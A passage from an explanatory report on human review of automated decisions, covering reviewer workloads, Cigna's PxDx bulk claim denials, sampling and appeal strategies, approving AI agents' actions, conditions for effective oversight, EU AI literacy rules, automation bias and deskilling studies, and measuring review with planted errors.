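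At ten minutes each, 10,000 files a month take about 1,667 hours to review. If holidays, meetings and training leave a full-time reviewer 120 hours a month for reading, the lender needs 14 reviewers. Three reviewers would have 360 hours, or a little over two minutes per file. If nobody can read a loan application properly in that time, the lender has to either hire more reviewers or stop telling applicants that someone reads every file.

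In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with about 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each request.

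Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and software picked out claims that did not match. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

Cigna wanted such a system because it made denying claims cheaper. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars. For small claims, it had been cheaper to pay. Signing denials in bulk removed most of that cost, which made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna had previously paid. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying,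 and to save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the plan would save money only if doctors spent almost no time on each file.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process for paying doctors faster that uses code-matching software, which it said was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that the process covers about 50 services, all common and cheap. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, Cigna said that the process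 denies nobody care, because it takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna rejects a claim.

If the former employees are right, the doctors did not examine the claims, so whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the value of the review. Cigna could argue more persuasively that a mismatch between two codes leaves a doctor little to judge. That may be true of many claims, but someone has to open the file to find out whether it is true of a particular claim.

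Two Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) that he allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. A company that writes human review into its rules may therefore have to defend the quality of that review in court. Cigna (2025) denied wrongdoing in its answer to the complaint and noted that Drozd had dismissed every plaintiff's claims for benefits and three plaintiffs' other claims.

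The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' sign-off was adequate. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked it to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

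### Choosing which files to open

A company that reviews only some files can select them by outcome, by how doubtful or serious they are, at random, or in response to complaints. The table applies these methods to the lender, assuming that its software refuses 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants and that 5% of the refused applicants appeal.

| Files reviewed | Number a month | Hours at ten minutes | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
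|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1,667 | None |
| All refusals | 3,000 | 500 | Loans granted by mistake |
| Scores near the threshold | 2,000 | 333 | Wrong outputs with a clear score |
| A random 2% | 200 | 33 | Those outside the sample |
| Appeals | 150 | 25 | Those that applicants don't dispute |

Having a person review every loan application that the software refuses protects the people with the most to lose, and the policy is easy to explain to applicants. But these reviewers can only turn refusals into approvals. They will approve some applicants who can repay and some who can't, while nobody reviews the loans that the software approved but should have refused. Those loans harm borrowers who can't repay them, as well as the lender.

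Adverse decisions can be hard to define. If a hospital's software gives a patient a low risk score, it hasn't refused her anything, but she may never get the extra care she needs. Nobody reviews her case because there is no refusal to review. A company will overlook such outcomes unless its definition of an adverse decision includes them.

**Doubtful outputs.** Sending uncertain cases to a person saves the most time when the software's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. Even equally accurate systems differ in this respect. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, including whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and its level of confidence. The researchers then looked for the rule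 that required the least clinician review while bringing overall reliability to 76%, and tested that rule on separate cases.

Without help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach the target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. For 10,000 cases a month at ten minutes per review, the difference is 160 hours a month. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not discover this until the reviewers fell behind. The questions concerned past treatment, and a 76% target would be far too low for most decisions about people, but the method works with any target. Managers also don't have to put a price on every error, because they can first decide how reliable the process has to be and then look for the cheapest way to achieve that.

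The danger is that software can be confident and wrong. The hotel receptionist's score of 46 was a clear rejection under the retailer's rules, so the recruiter never saw it. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives public-sector evidence of how unreliable a confidence score can be. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups with different instructions. All eight matched human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But a rule that a person should check every output with a confidence score below 0.99 selected 0.9% of the outputs with one set-up and 41.0% with another.

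At the lender's volume, review would take between 15 and 683 hours a month, depending on the set-up. The set-ups differed so much partly because of how the software extracted the score. It used the probability of a topic code at one point in the model's text, which was not necessarily the probability of the model's final answer. A manager who sees "99%" on a screen cannot know this, so the lender has to check how often outputs with a given score are right before using the score to decide who gets a reviewer.

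Running a second model and reviewing only the disagreements is a common alternative, but it fails when the models make the same mistake. All eight of Yorke's set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human one for 191 questions, or about 16%, so a reviewer who saw only the disagreements between set-ups would have missed them. Some of these may be mistakes by the human coders, since the topic of a political question is open to interpretation. The set-ups also all used the same model, and different models might disagree more often.

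A company can send the most serious cases to a person, but somebody has to classify them first, often with little information. A lender might review only loans above €20,000, although an applicant who is refused €800 for a car repair can lose her job. Cigna's PxDx system was for cheap treatments, so a rule based on the price of a claim would have left those denials unread too.

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the assessments staff had been doing of whether new features might harm users, for example by invading their privacy. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an instant decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in areas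 such as risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and press reports of an internal memo linked the cuts to its more automated process.

These reviews covered products, but a lender would use the same method to sort individual cases. It is sensible to spend less time reviewing a new button colour than a feature for teenagers. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the people who answer it want to launch the product, and their answers help determine whether anyone else reviews it. A company that sorts cases this way should have someone with no stake in the result check some of the cases labelled low-risk.

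Reviewing a **random sample** is the only method that takes little time and still includes outputs the software rates as high-confidence and decisions about people who would never complain. But it corrects few mistakes. If 5% of the lender's outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten of the month's 500 mistakes.

Samples also miss rare faults. If one application in a thousand triggers a particular error, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The lender can improve its chances of finding such errors by sampling more heavily from unusual applications, such as those from people with foreign qualifications or several part-time jobs, but the sample will then no longer represent all applicants.

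**Appeals.** Reviewing only the decisions people appeal takes the least reviewer time, but it is also the least reliable way to catch mistakes. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of its 300,000 denials were wrong and the people affected appealed at that rate, 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes would reach a reviewer. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica what an insurer might conclude: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

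Even a determined person may need more than one appeal to overturn a denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill for a blood test after Cigna called it medically unnecessary. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Many people with a $350 bill have neither his medical training nor his persistence. One case cannot show how many denials were wrong, but it does show how reading the record could improve on only comparing two codes.

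The lender would do better to combine these methods. It could review the 2,000 applications near the threshold, a random 200 of the others, and all appeals. This would take about 390 hours a month, less than a quarter of the time for full review. The lender could use the random sample to estimate the error rate among applications with scores far from the threshold. With the values in the first table, review is worthwhile when more than about 4.2% of outputs are wrong, so if the sample suggested an error rate of 8%, the lender should widen the band it reviews. Any refusals that nobody reviews would still be solely automated decisions, and the lender would have the legal duties that apply to them.

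### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

A company with enough reviewers this year may have too few next year, because AI can increase the amount of material that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's 802 developers reviewed program code rather than decisions about people, but few other studies follow a company's reviewers for so long.

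In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of completed *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they take effect). The company reached this goal in April 2026, when about 90% of the changes were labeled as written by AI. By then there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

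| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of proposed changes tripled, so the percentages understate the growth in unreviewed ones. For every 100 changes proposed at the start, about 310 were proposed by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the figures don't measure how many changes nobody properly examined.

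The code did not become visibly worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The missing reviews may therefore have been of a kind that rarely found problems, in which case the company was right to save the time. He and colleagues are more cautious, because these measures miss many defects, breakdowns and code that has become harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so other companies may see less growth and less strain.

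For a company that makes decisions about people, the target itself is the greater concern. It counted completed changes, so it measured the extra output but not the decline in review. A lender that rewards staff for applications settled per day would have the same problem, and it is harder to win back a refused borrower than to fix a faulty line of code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking what people no longer read. Their company moved towards automatic approval late in the study, after the reviewers' workload had already grown.

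### Approving an agent's actions one by one

AI agents make this counting harder because they take many actions before there is a result to review. Suppose the lender's agent takes forty actions per application, such as opening bank statements, reading the applicant's salary, asking for a missing payslip, calculating what she can afford and writing a letter. An employee who approves each action in 15 seconds spends ten minutes on the application, as long as a reviewer who reads the finished file. But 10,000 applications produce 400,000 requests for approval.

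Nearly all of these requests will be harmless. If the agent gets 999 out of 1,000 actions right, it still makes at least one mistake in about 4% of applications. But the employee sees only one mistake per thousand requests. On average, she clicks "approve" for more than four hours between mistakes, and reviewers who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

A single action gives a reviewer little to judge. If the agent mistakes a gross salary for a net one in its fifth action, the next 35 actions can all be reasonable given the wrong figure. In other cases, the harm comes from a combination of routine actions. For example, she may approve opening a customer's file and then approve sending an email without noticing that the email contains the file.

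At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers received only the finished change, however many steps the agent had taken to write it, and they still could not keep up. If the company had also asked them to approve every command, they would have had many more requests to review in the same amount of time.

Approval during the work is also harder to test. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a company can evaluate a final check by replaying saved results and checking what a different review rule would have caught. If a person intervenes halfway, the agent's later actions change, so the company has to run or simulate the whole task again. A vendor's list of approval buttons is therefore weak evidence that the buttons prevent anything.

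A company can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that much of the later work depends on, and restrict the rest by technical means. The lender could let its agent read account data but not change it, and block emails to anyone except the applicant. These limits work only against dangers somebody has thought of, so the lender would still need to review a sample of complete records of the agent's work. But it might then need employees to approve only two of the forty actions, the calculation of income and the final letter. In the same 1,667 hours a month, they could spend five minutes on each approval instead of 15 seconds.

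## What must reviewers and the rest of the company understand?

Giving the lender's employee five minutes per approval helps only if she can recognise a wrong income figure and act on it. A course can teach her to spot the figure. But her manager decides whether she may stop the letter, and the people who set up the software decide whether she sees the bank statement, so they all need to understand her work.

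### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to define when a person overseeing an AI system is effective. In their view, that person needs the power to affect the outcome (*causal power*), enough knowledge of the situation (*epistemic access*), *self-control* and *fitting intentions*.

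A person has causal power if her actions can change the result. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone who reviews university applications with software may only need to be able to disregard its advice and report problems to the developer. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. At the retailer, a recruiter might click "invite" for an applicant with 63 points, but high scorers could fill the interview calendar before anyone processes her click.

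Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The recruiter needs to know what information the software used, which applicants it tends to score wrongly, and what happens to someone she puts on hold, but she doesn't need to understand the mathematics behind a score.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, as can a task uneventful enough to make a normal person's mind wander. An employer that designs such a task is partly to blame when that happens.

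A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions is an extreme example of someone without such intentions, but an ordinary conflict of roles can also weaken them. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason not to correct it.

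| Condition | What the retailer has to provide | How it might fail to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Overrides that take effect at once | Each override waits for a manager's signature |
| Knowledge | The application, the main factors in the score, and the software's known weaknesses | The screen shows only the score |
| Self-control | Enough time, breaks and some variety | Recruiters confirm scores for six hours without a break |
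| Intentions | Targets that reward good decisions | Recruiters get a bonus for filling posts quickly |

The four conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a theory to test. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the job. This makes the theory hard to test, since whenever a recruiter misses a wrong score, anyone can say afterwards that she must have known too little. But a company can go through the list beforehand and, for each missing item, name someone who could supply it.

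The list also helps decide when a company may fairly blame a reviewer. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for a result if she has power, knowledge and self-control. By that test, the recruiter with 48 seconds per file is not to blame, because she lacks the knowledge. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. These findings describe how participants felt and do not show that people with a real choice prevent more crashes.

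In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrated on borderline grades, or picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

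Letting reviewers pick the tests they enjoy may keep them motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors. A company that gives its recruiters more files than they can read should tell them which ones to read first. Workshop participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other reviewers. The workshops could not show whether meeting these requests would help reviewers catch a larger share of errors.

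### What each role has to know

According to Sterz and colleagues, training can support all four conditions, but time pressure, conflicting roles and badly designed jobs can still undermine them. Reviewers rarely control any of these pressures on their work.

| Role | What they must know | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | What the software read, where it tends to fail, and what she may change | She confirms wrong outputs or overrides right ones |
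| Line manager | How long a careful review takes | He sets a quota that leaves no time to read |
| Buyer of the system | How often it is wrong about people like the company's own applicants | Reviewers have no idea how many mistakes to expect |
| Technical staff | Which decisions depend on each score | A routine update changes who gets rejected |
| Legal staff | What reviewers do in practice | The company treats automated decisions as human ones |
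| Board | Which decisions software settles, and what review costs | It promises a review that nobody has time to carry out |
| Employees who use AI informally | That asking a chatbot to choose between people can settle what happens to them | They reject people without any record or review |

Technical staff can cause harm by adopting an improvement. Suppose the vendor releases a version that ranks applicants slightly better but scores everyone three points lower. An analyst who looks only at the ranking will welcome it, but if the threshold stays at 50, the system will automatically reject everyone who would have scored 50, 51 or 52. An analyst who knows what the threshold does can lower it to 47 the same day.

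A lawyer can make a similar mistake by reading only the company's documents. In the ICO's example, a manager was trained to review every score but only glanced at the red ones, and the training materials would have looked fine. The lawyer would learn more by sitting next to a recruiter for an hour. The board should see how much work a promise requires alongside its wording. "A person reads every application before we reject it" commits the retailer to 50 hours of reading for the 600 applicants below the threshold.

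### Why a trained recruiter is not enough

Suppose the retailer has trained its recruiter well, but her manager then sets a target of 30 files an hour. That leaves two minutes per file, and she needs five to read one properly. She has learned to phone applicants about unexplained gaps, but a ten-minute call takes up the time for five files. She has to either miss the target or skim the files, and more training would only make her more aware of what she overlooks. Her manager could find out how long the work takes by reviewing twenty files himself before setting a target.

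The buyer can leave the reviewer just as helpless by not getting an estimate of the system's error rate. Suppose she overrides 30 of the 300 recommendations. If 40 of them are wrong, 30 overrides may be too few. If only 6 are wrong, at least 24 of her overrides turn a right recommendation into a wrong one. She can't tell which situation she is in without an estimate, and the best time for the retailer to ask for one is before it signs the contract, when it has the most influence over the vendor.

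A vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" may not hold for the buyer's applicants, because it may come from other jobs, other countries or an older version of the software. The buyer needs to ask whom the vendor tested, what it counted as a right answer, and how the results differed between groups of applicants. If the vendor has no figures for customer service staff in shops, the retailer could run a trial in which recruiters assess 200 applications without seeing the scores, and then compare their decisions with the software's. This would measure disagreement rather than error, but the recruiters could examine the disagreements to learn what kinds of mistakes they and the software make.

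A company can't review a decision it doesn't know it is making. For example, a store manager who gets 60 applications for two weekend jobs might paste the CVs into a chatbot, ask for the best eight and forward those to the recruiter. Even if she read all eight carefully, the other 52 applicants would already have been rejected by software that nobody had tested or recorded. The manager may believe that the chatbot only helped him sort the applications.

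A list of the AI products the retailer has bought would not include this chatbot, and it might miss a ranking feature added in an update to the personnel software. The retailer would learn more by asking each department whether any software determines which people its staff don't look at. Staff would answer more honestly if the retailer promised not to punish anyone for their reply.

### Article 4: a duty to support AI literacy

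In the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act gives companies a legal duty to work on AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system with awareness of its limits and risks. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, compares the Act's text before and after the changes of 27 July 2026.

Under the old version, companies that develop or use AI had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, which advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

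The duty still covers a company's own employees and others who operate or use the system on its behalf, so the retailer has to think about temporary recruiters and any agency that screens applicants for it. It must also consider what all these users already know, the setting, and the people it uses the system on. A general talk on chatbots would poorly suit people who decide on job applications. The vendor's literacy duty is towards its own staff, so the retailer cannot assume that training comes with the software.

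One argument for the change is that an employer can arrange a course but cannot control what each person remembers. Small companies may also find examples from the Commission easier to follow than the word "sufficient". AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the outcome mainly because the duty survived, and calls the new version a pragmatic recalibration. AI Campus offers courses on AI, so it has an interest in companies still needing them.

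The main argument against the change is that it removes the only standard for what staff must actually know. Under the old wording, an authority could ask whether the retailer's recruiters knew enough to review scores. Now it can ask whether the retailer took supporting measures, and the retailer might point to a twenty-minute video. Training already appears limited, since only 31% of companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO count disclosed any AI training and 12% disclosed a comprehensive programme.

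Both sides can easily exaggerate the difference. The old text required only a company's best efforts, so it did not guarantee anyone's knowledge either. For recruitment software, Article 26 will separately require competent and trained overseers from December 2027. The weaker wording therefore matters most until then, and for AI systems outside the high-risk list. Still, the legislators could have kept a standard for the group without making companies guarantee each individual's knowledge. For example, they could have asked for evidence that most reviewers can find typical mistakes after the course.

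### Does training help people find mistakes?

Such evidence would be valuable because it is not obvious that training works. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training got better at identifying them later. They also report that training reviewers and showing them confidence scores seem to have inconsistent benefits.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians with AI training cope with wrong advice. The 44 physicians, who took part between June and August 2025, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.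 The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

| | Advice without errors | Errors for three of six patients | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

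These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by an average of about 28 points for the other three. That is a large loss for people who had spent 20 hours learning to use such a system critically.

The physicians did not copy all the errors, however. To reach 76.1%, they must have been right about roughly half of the patients for whom the advice was wrong, even if they were right about all the others. Their medical knowledge or the course may have helped them. Some may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

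The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training made them better at finding mistakes, because it had no untrained group. It also leaves open whether the training mainly made them more confident, because both of its main outcomes concerned accuracy.

Two related trials also cannot show what training adds, because all their participants had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a nudge, a small prompt meant to change behaviour, on 72 physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tests the effect of the language model on 60 physicians. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and give both halves the same right and wrong outputs.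 Until a company has such evidence, it should treat its training course as an experiment.

Training that teaches reviewers only to distrust AI could also do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and physicians' reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access scored far below the model, so they might have gained more from learning when to accept its answers than from another warning about errors.

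### Can reviewers lose their skill?

A company may train a recruiter well and then weaken her skill by letting software do most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres. As Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

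Before the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies. Afterwards the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and the doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after.

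This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients differed between the two periods, although one difference would tend to make a drop less likely, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Zhou's more serious objections are that other differences may remain, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because doctors who hurry find less, with or without AI.

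The doctors may well have been in a hurry. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The 1,382 must include examinations done with AI, since only 648 were done without it. If the same doctors did nearly twice as many examinations in the same time, the extra work could explain part of the drop.

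Even if the drop is real, doctors may not have become worse at their job overall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may practise that skill less and put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that clinical trials should now test whether the effect is real.

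A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

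| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and examinations, these doctors' results once the AI was removed were about the same as at the start, so they had not lost skill or learned anything lasting from it. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

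The Norwegian trial had the advantage of following the same doctors throughout, but it was also small. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the beginning, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate but includes some smaller losses. The two studies also used different AI products and counted different growths.

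Loss of skill remains a reasonable concern after these studies, but nobody has established that it happens, even in colonoscopy. The evidence applies less directly to recruitment, because a recruiter weighs up a career rather than searching for a spot on a screen. But a recruiter who starts from a recommendation every day may also get out of practice, and a new recruiter may never learn to judge an application without one. Regular practice without scores costs little, so the retailer need not wait for better evidence before introducing it.

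### A training plan for the retailer

The retailer has three recruiters, one recruitment manager, one buyer, two analysts, one lawyer, six directors and forty store managers who sometimes choose their own staff. It first trains the people who can change the recruiters' working conditions. If it trained the recruiters first, they would practise before the error rates were known and then return to a quota of 30 files an hour.

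| Role | Hours per person in the first year | What they should be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 1 | Name the decisions that software settles, and approve the cost of each promised review |
| Buyer | 3 | Obtain error rates, say what they leave out, and make the vendor announce new versions |
| Analysts | 4 | Check how an update changes rejections, and switch the software off if necessary |
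| Lawyer | 3 | Watch a review and judge whether a person made the decision |
| Recruitment manager | 4 | Set a workload based on files he has reviewed himself |
| Recruiters | 20 | Find mistakes, leave right recommendations alone, and report faults they cannot correct |
| Store managers | 0.75 | Recognise when a chatbot is choosing between people, and report it before they use the result |

This adds up to 114 working hours. The recruiters account for 60 of them, because each spends one day on the course and one hour a month on practice.

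The course day starts with an hour on what the software reads and the mistakes the retailer already knows it makes. The recruiters then review 40 old applications. The analysts have planted errors in eight of the recommendations, and a careful reader can prove each error from the file. For example, one of the software's summaries leaves out a job on the second page of the CV, and another counts five years of work as one. The other 32 recommendations are right, so a recruiter who distrusts everything will also do badly.

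A reasonable first goal is to find at least six of the eight mistakes and change no more than two of the 32 right recommendations. At those rates, a recruiter with 300 files and 40 wrong recommendations would correct 30 mistakes and introduce about 16, which leaves 26. If only 6 were wrong, the recruiter would raise the number of mistakes to about 20. The buyer's error rate therefore determines how good the recruiters have to be, and whether the retailer should ask them to review these files at all. Eight planted mistakes are too few to measure anyone's ability precisely, so a recruiter who finds only five should get more practice rather than a bad appraisal.

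At the end of the day, the analysts show scores for 200 applicants, in which people over fifty score slightly lower at every level of experience. No recruiter can correct this pattern file by file, so the recruiters practise writing a report that an analyst can use, with the file numbers, what they noticed and how often.

In the monthly hour, each recruiter assesses ten new applications without seeing the scores and writes down her decisions. She then looks at the scores and discusses the differences with her colleagues. This keeps her in practice and gives the recruiters contact with one another, which participants in the grading workshops asked for. If the retailer needs to save time, it should shorten the introductory talk before it drops this hour.

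## How can a company tell whether its review works?

After a year of monthly practice, the retailer's directors will want to know whether the recruiters have become better at finding the software's mistakes. A company can easily claim that somebody checks the software. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The survey did not measure how many errors those checks found.

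### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect because the software can count it. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 20 |
| Right outputs changed | 0 | 30 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 40% |
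| Wrongful override rate | 0% | 3.2% |
| Errors left after review | 0 | 60 |

A manager who sees only the 5% cannot tell Team A, whose review is perfect, from Team B, which leaves ten more errors than the software would have made alone.

In 2019 the ICO wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The second condition is essential because careful reviewers also agree with accurate software. A high override rate is no better evidence of effective review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases.

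Even the catch rate can mislead when a manager looks at it alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the problem through signal detection theory, which separates two qualities of a reviewer. Her *sensitivity* is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, and her *criterion* is how much evidence she wants before she overrides. The usual measure of sensitivity is

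*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For Team B, this gives −0.25 − (−1.86), or about 1.6. Suppose its manager now tells everyone to be more critical, and the catch rate rises to 60% while the wrongful override rate rises to 8.8%. The result is still about 1.6. The team now corrects 30 wrong outputs instead of 20, but it also changes 84 right ones, which leaves 104 errors. Its reviewers have become readier to override without becoming better at spotting mistakes.

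*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies measuring only accuracy or agreement miss such shifts. A lower criterion can still be sensible in a hospital, where a missed illness may do far more harm than a second examination. The formula assumes that reviewers' doubts vary equally for right and wrong outputs, so small differences in *d′* mean little.

### Planting errors

To calculate either rate, a company needs cases whose correct answers are known. The retailer can create these *seeded cases* from old applications where the correct outcome is clear from the file. Its analysts attach a wrong recommendation to 60 of them and a correct one to 240, remove the names, and mix them into the recruiters' normal work over several months. The system has to stop these files from triggering real letters. Afterwards, the analysts count how many of the 60 wrong recommendations the recruiters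 corrected and how many of the 240 correct ones they reversed.

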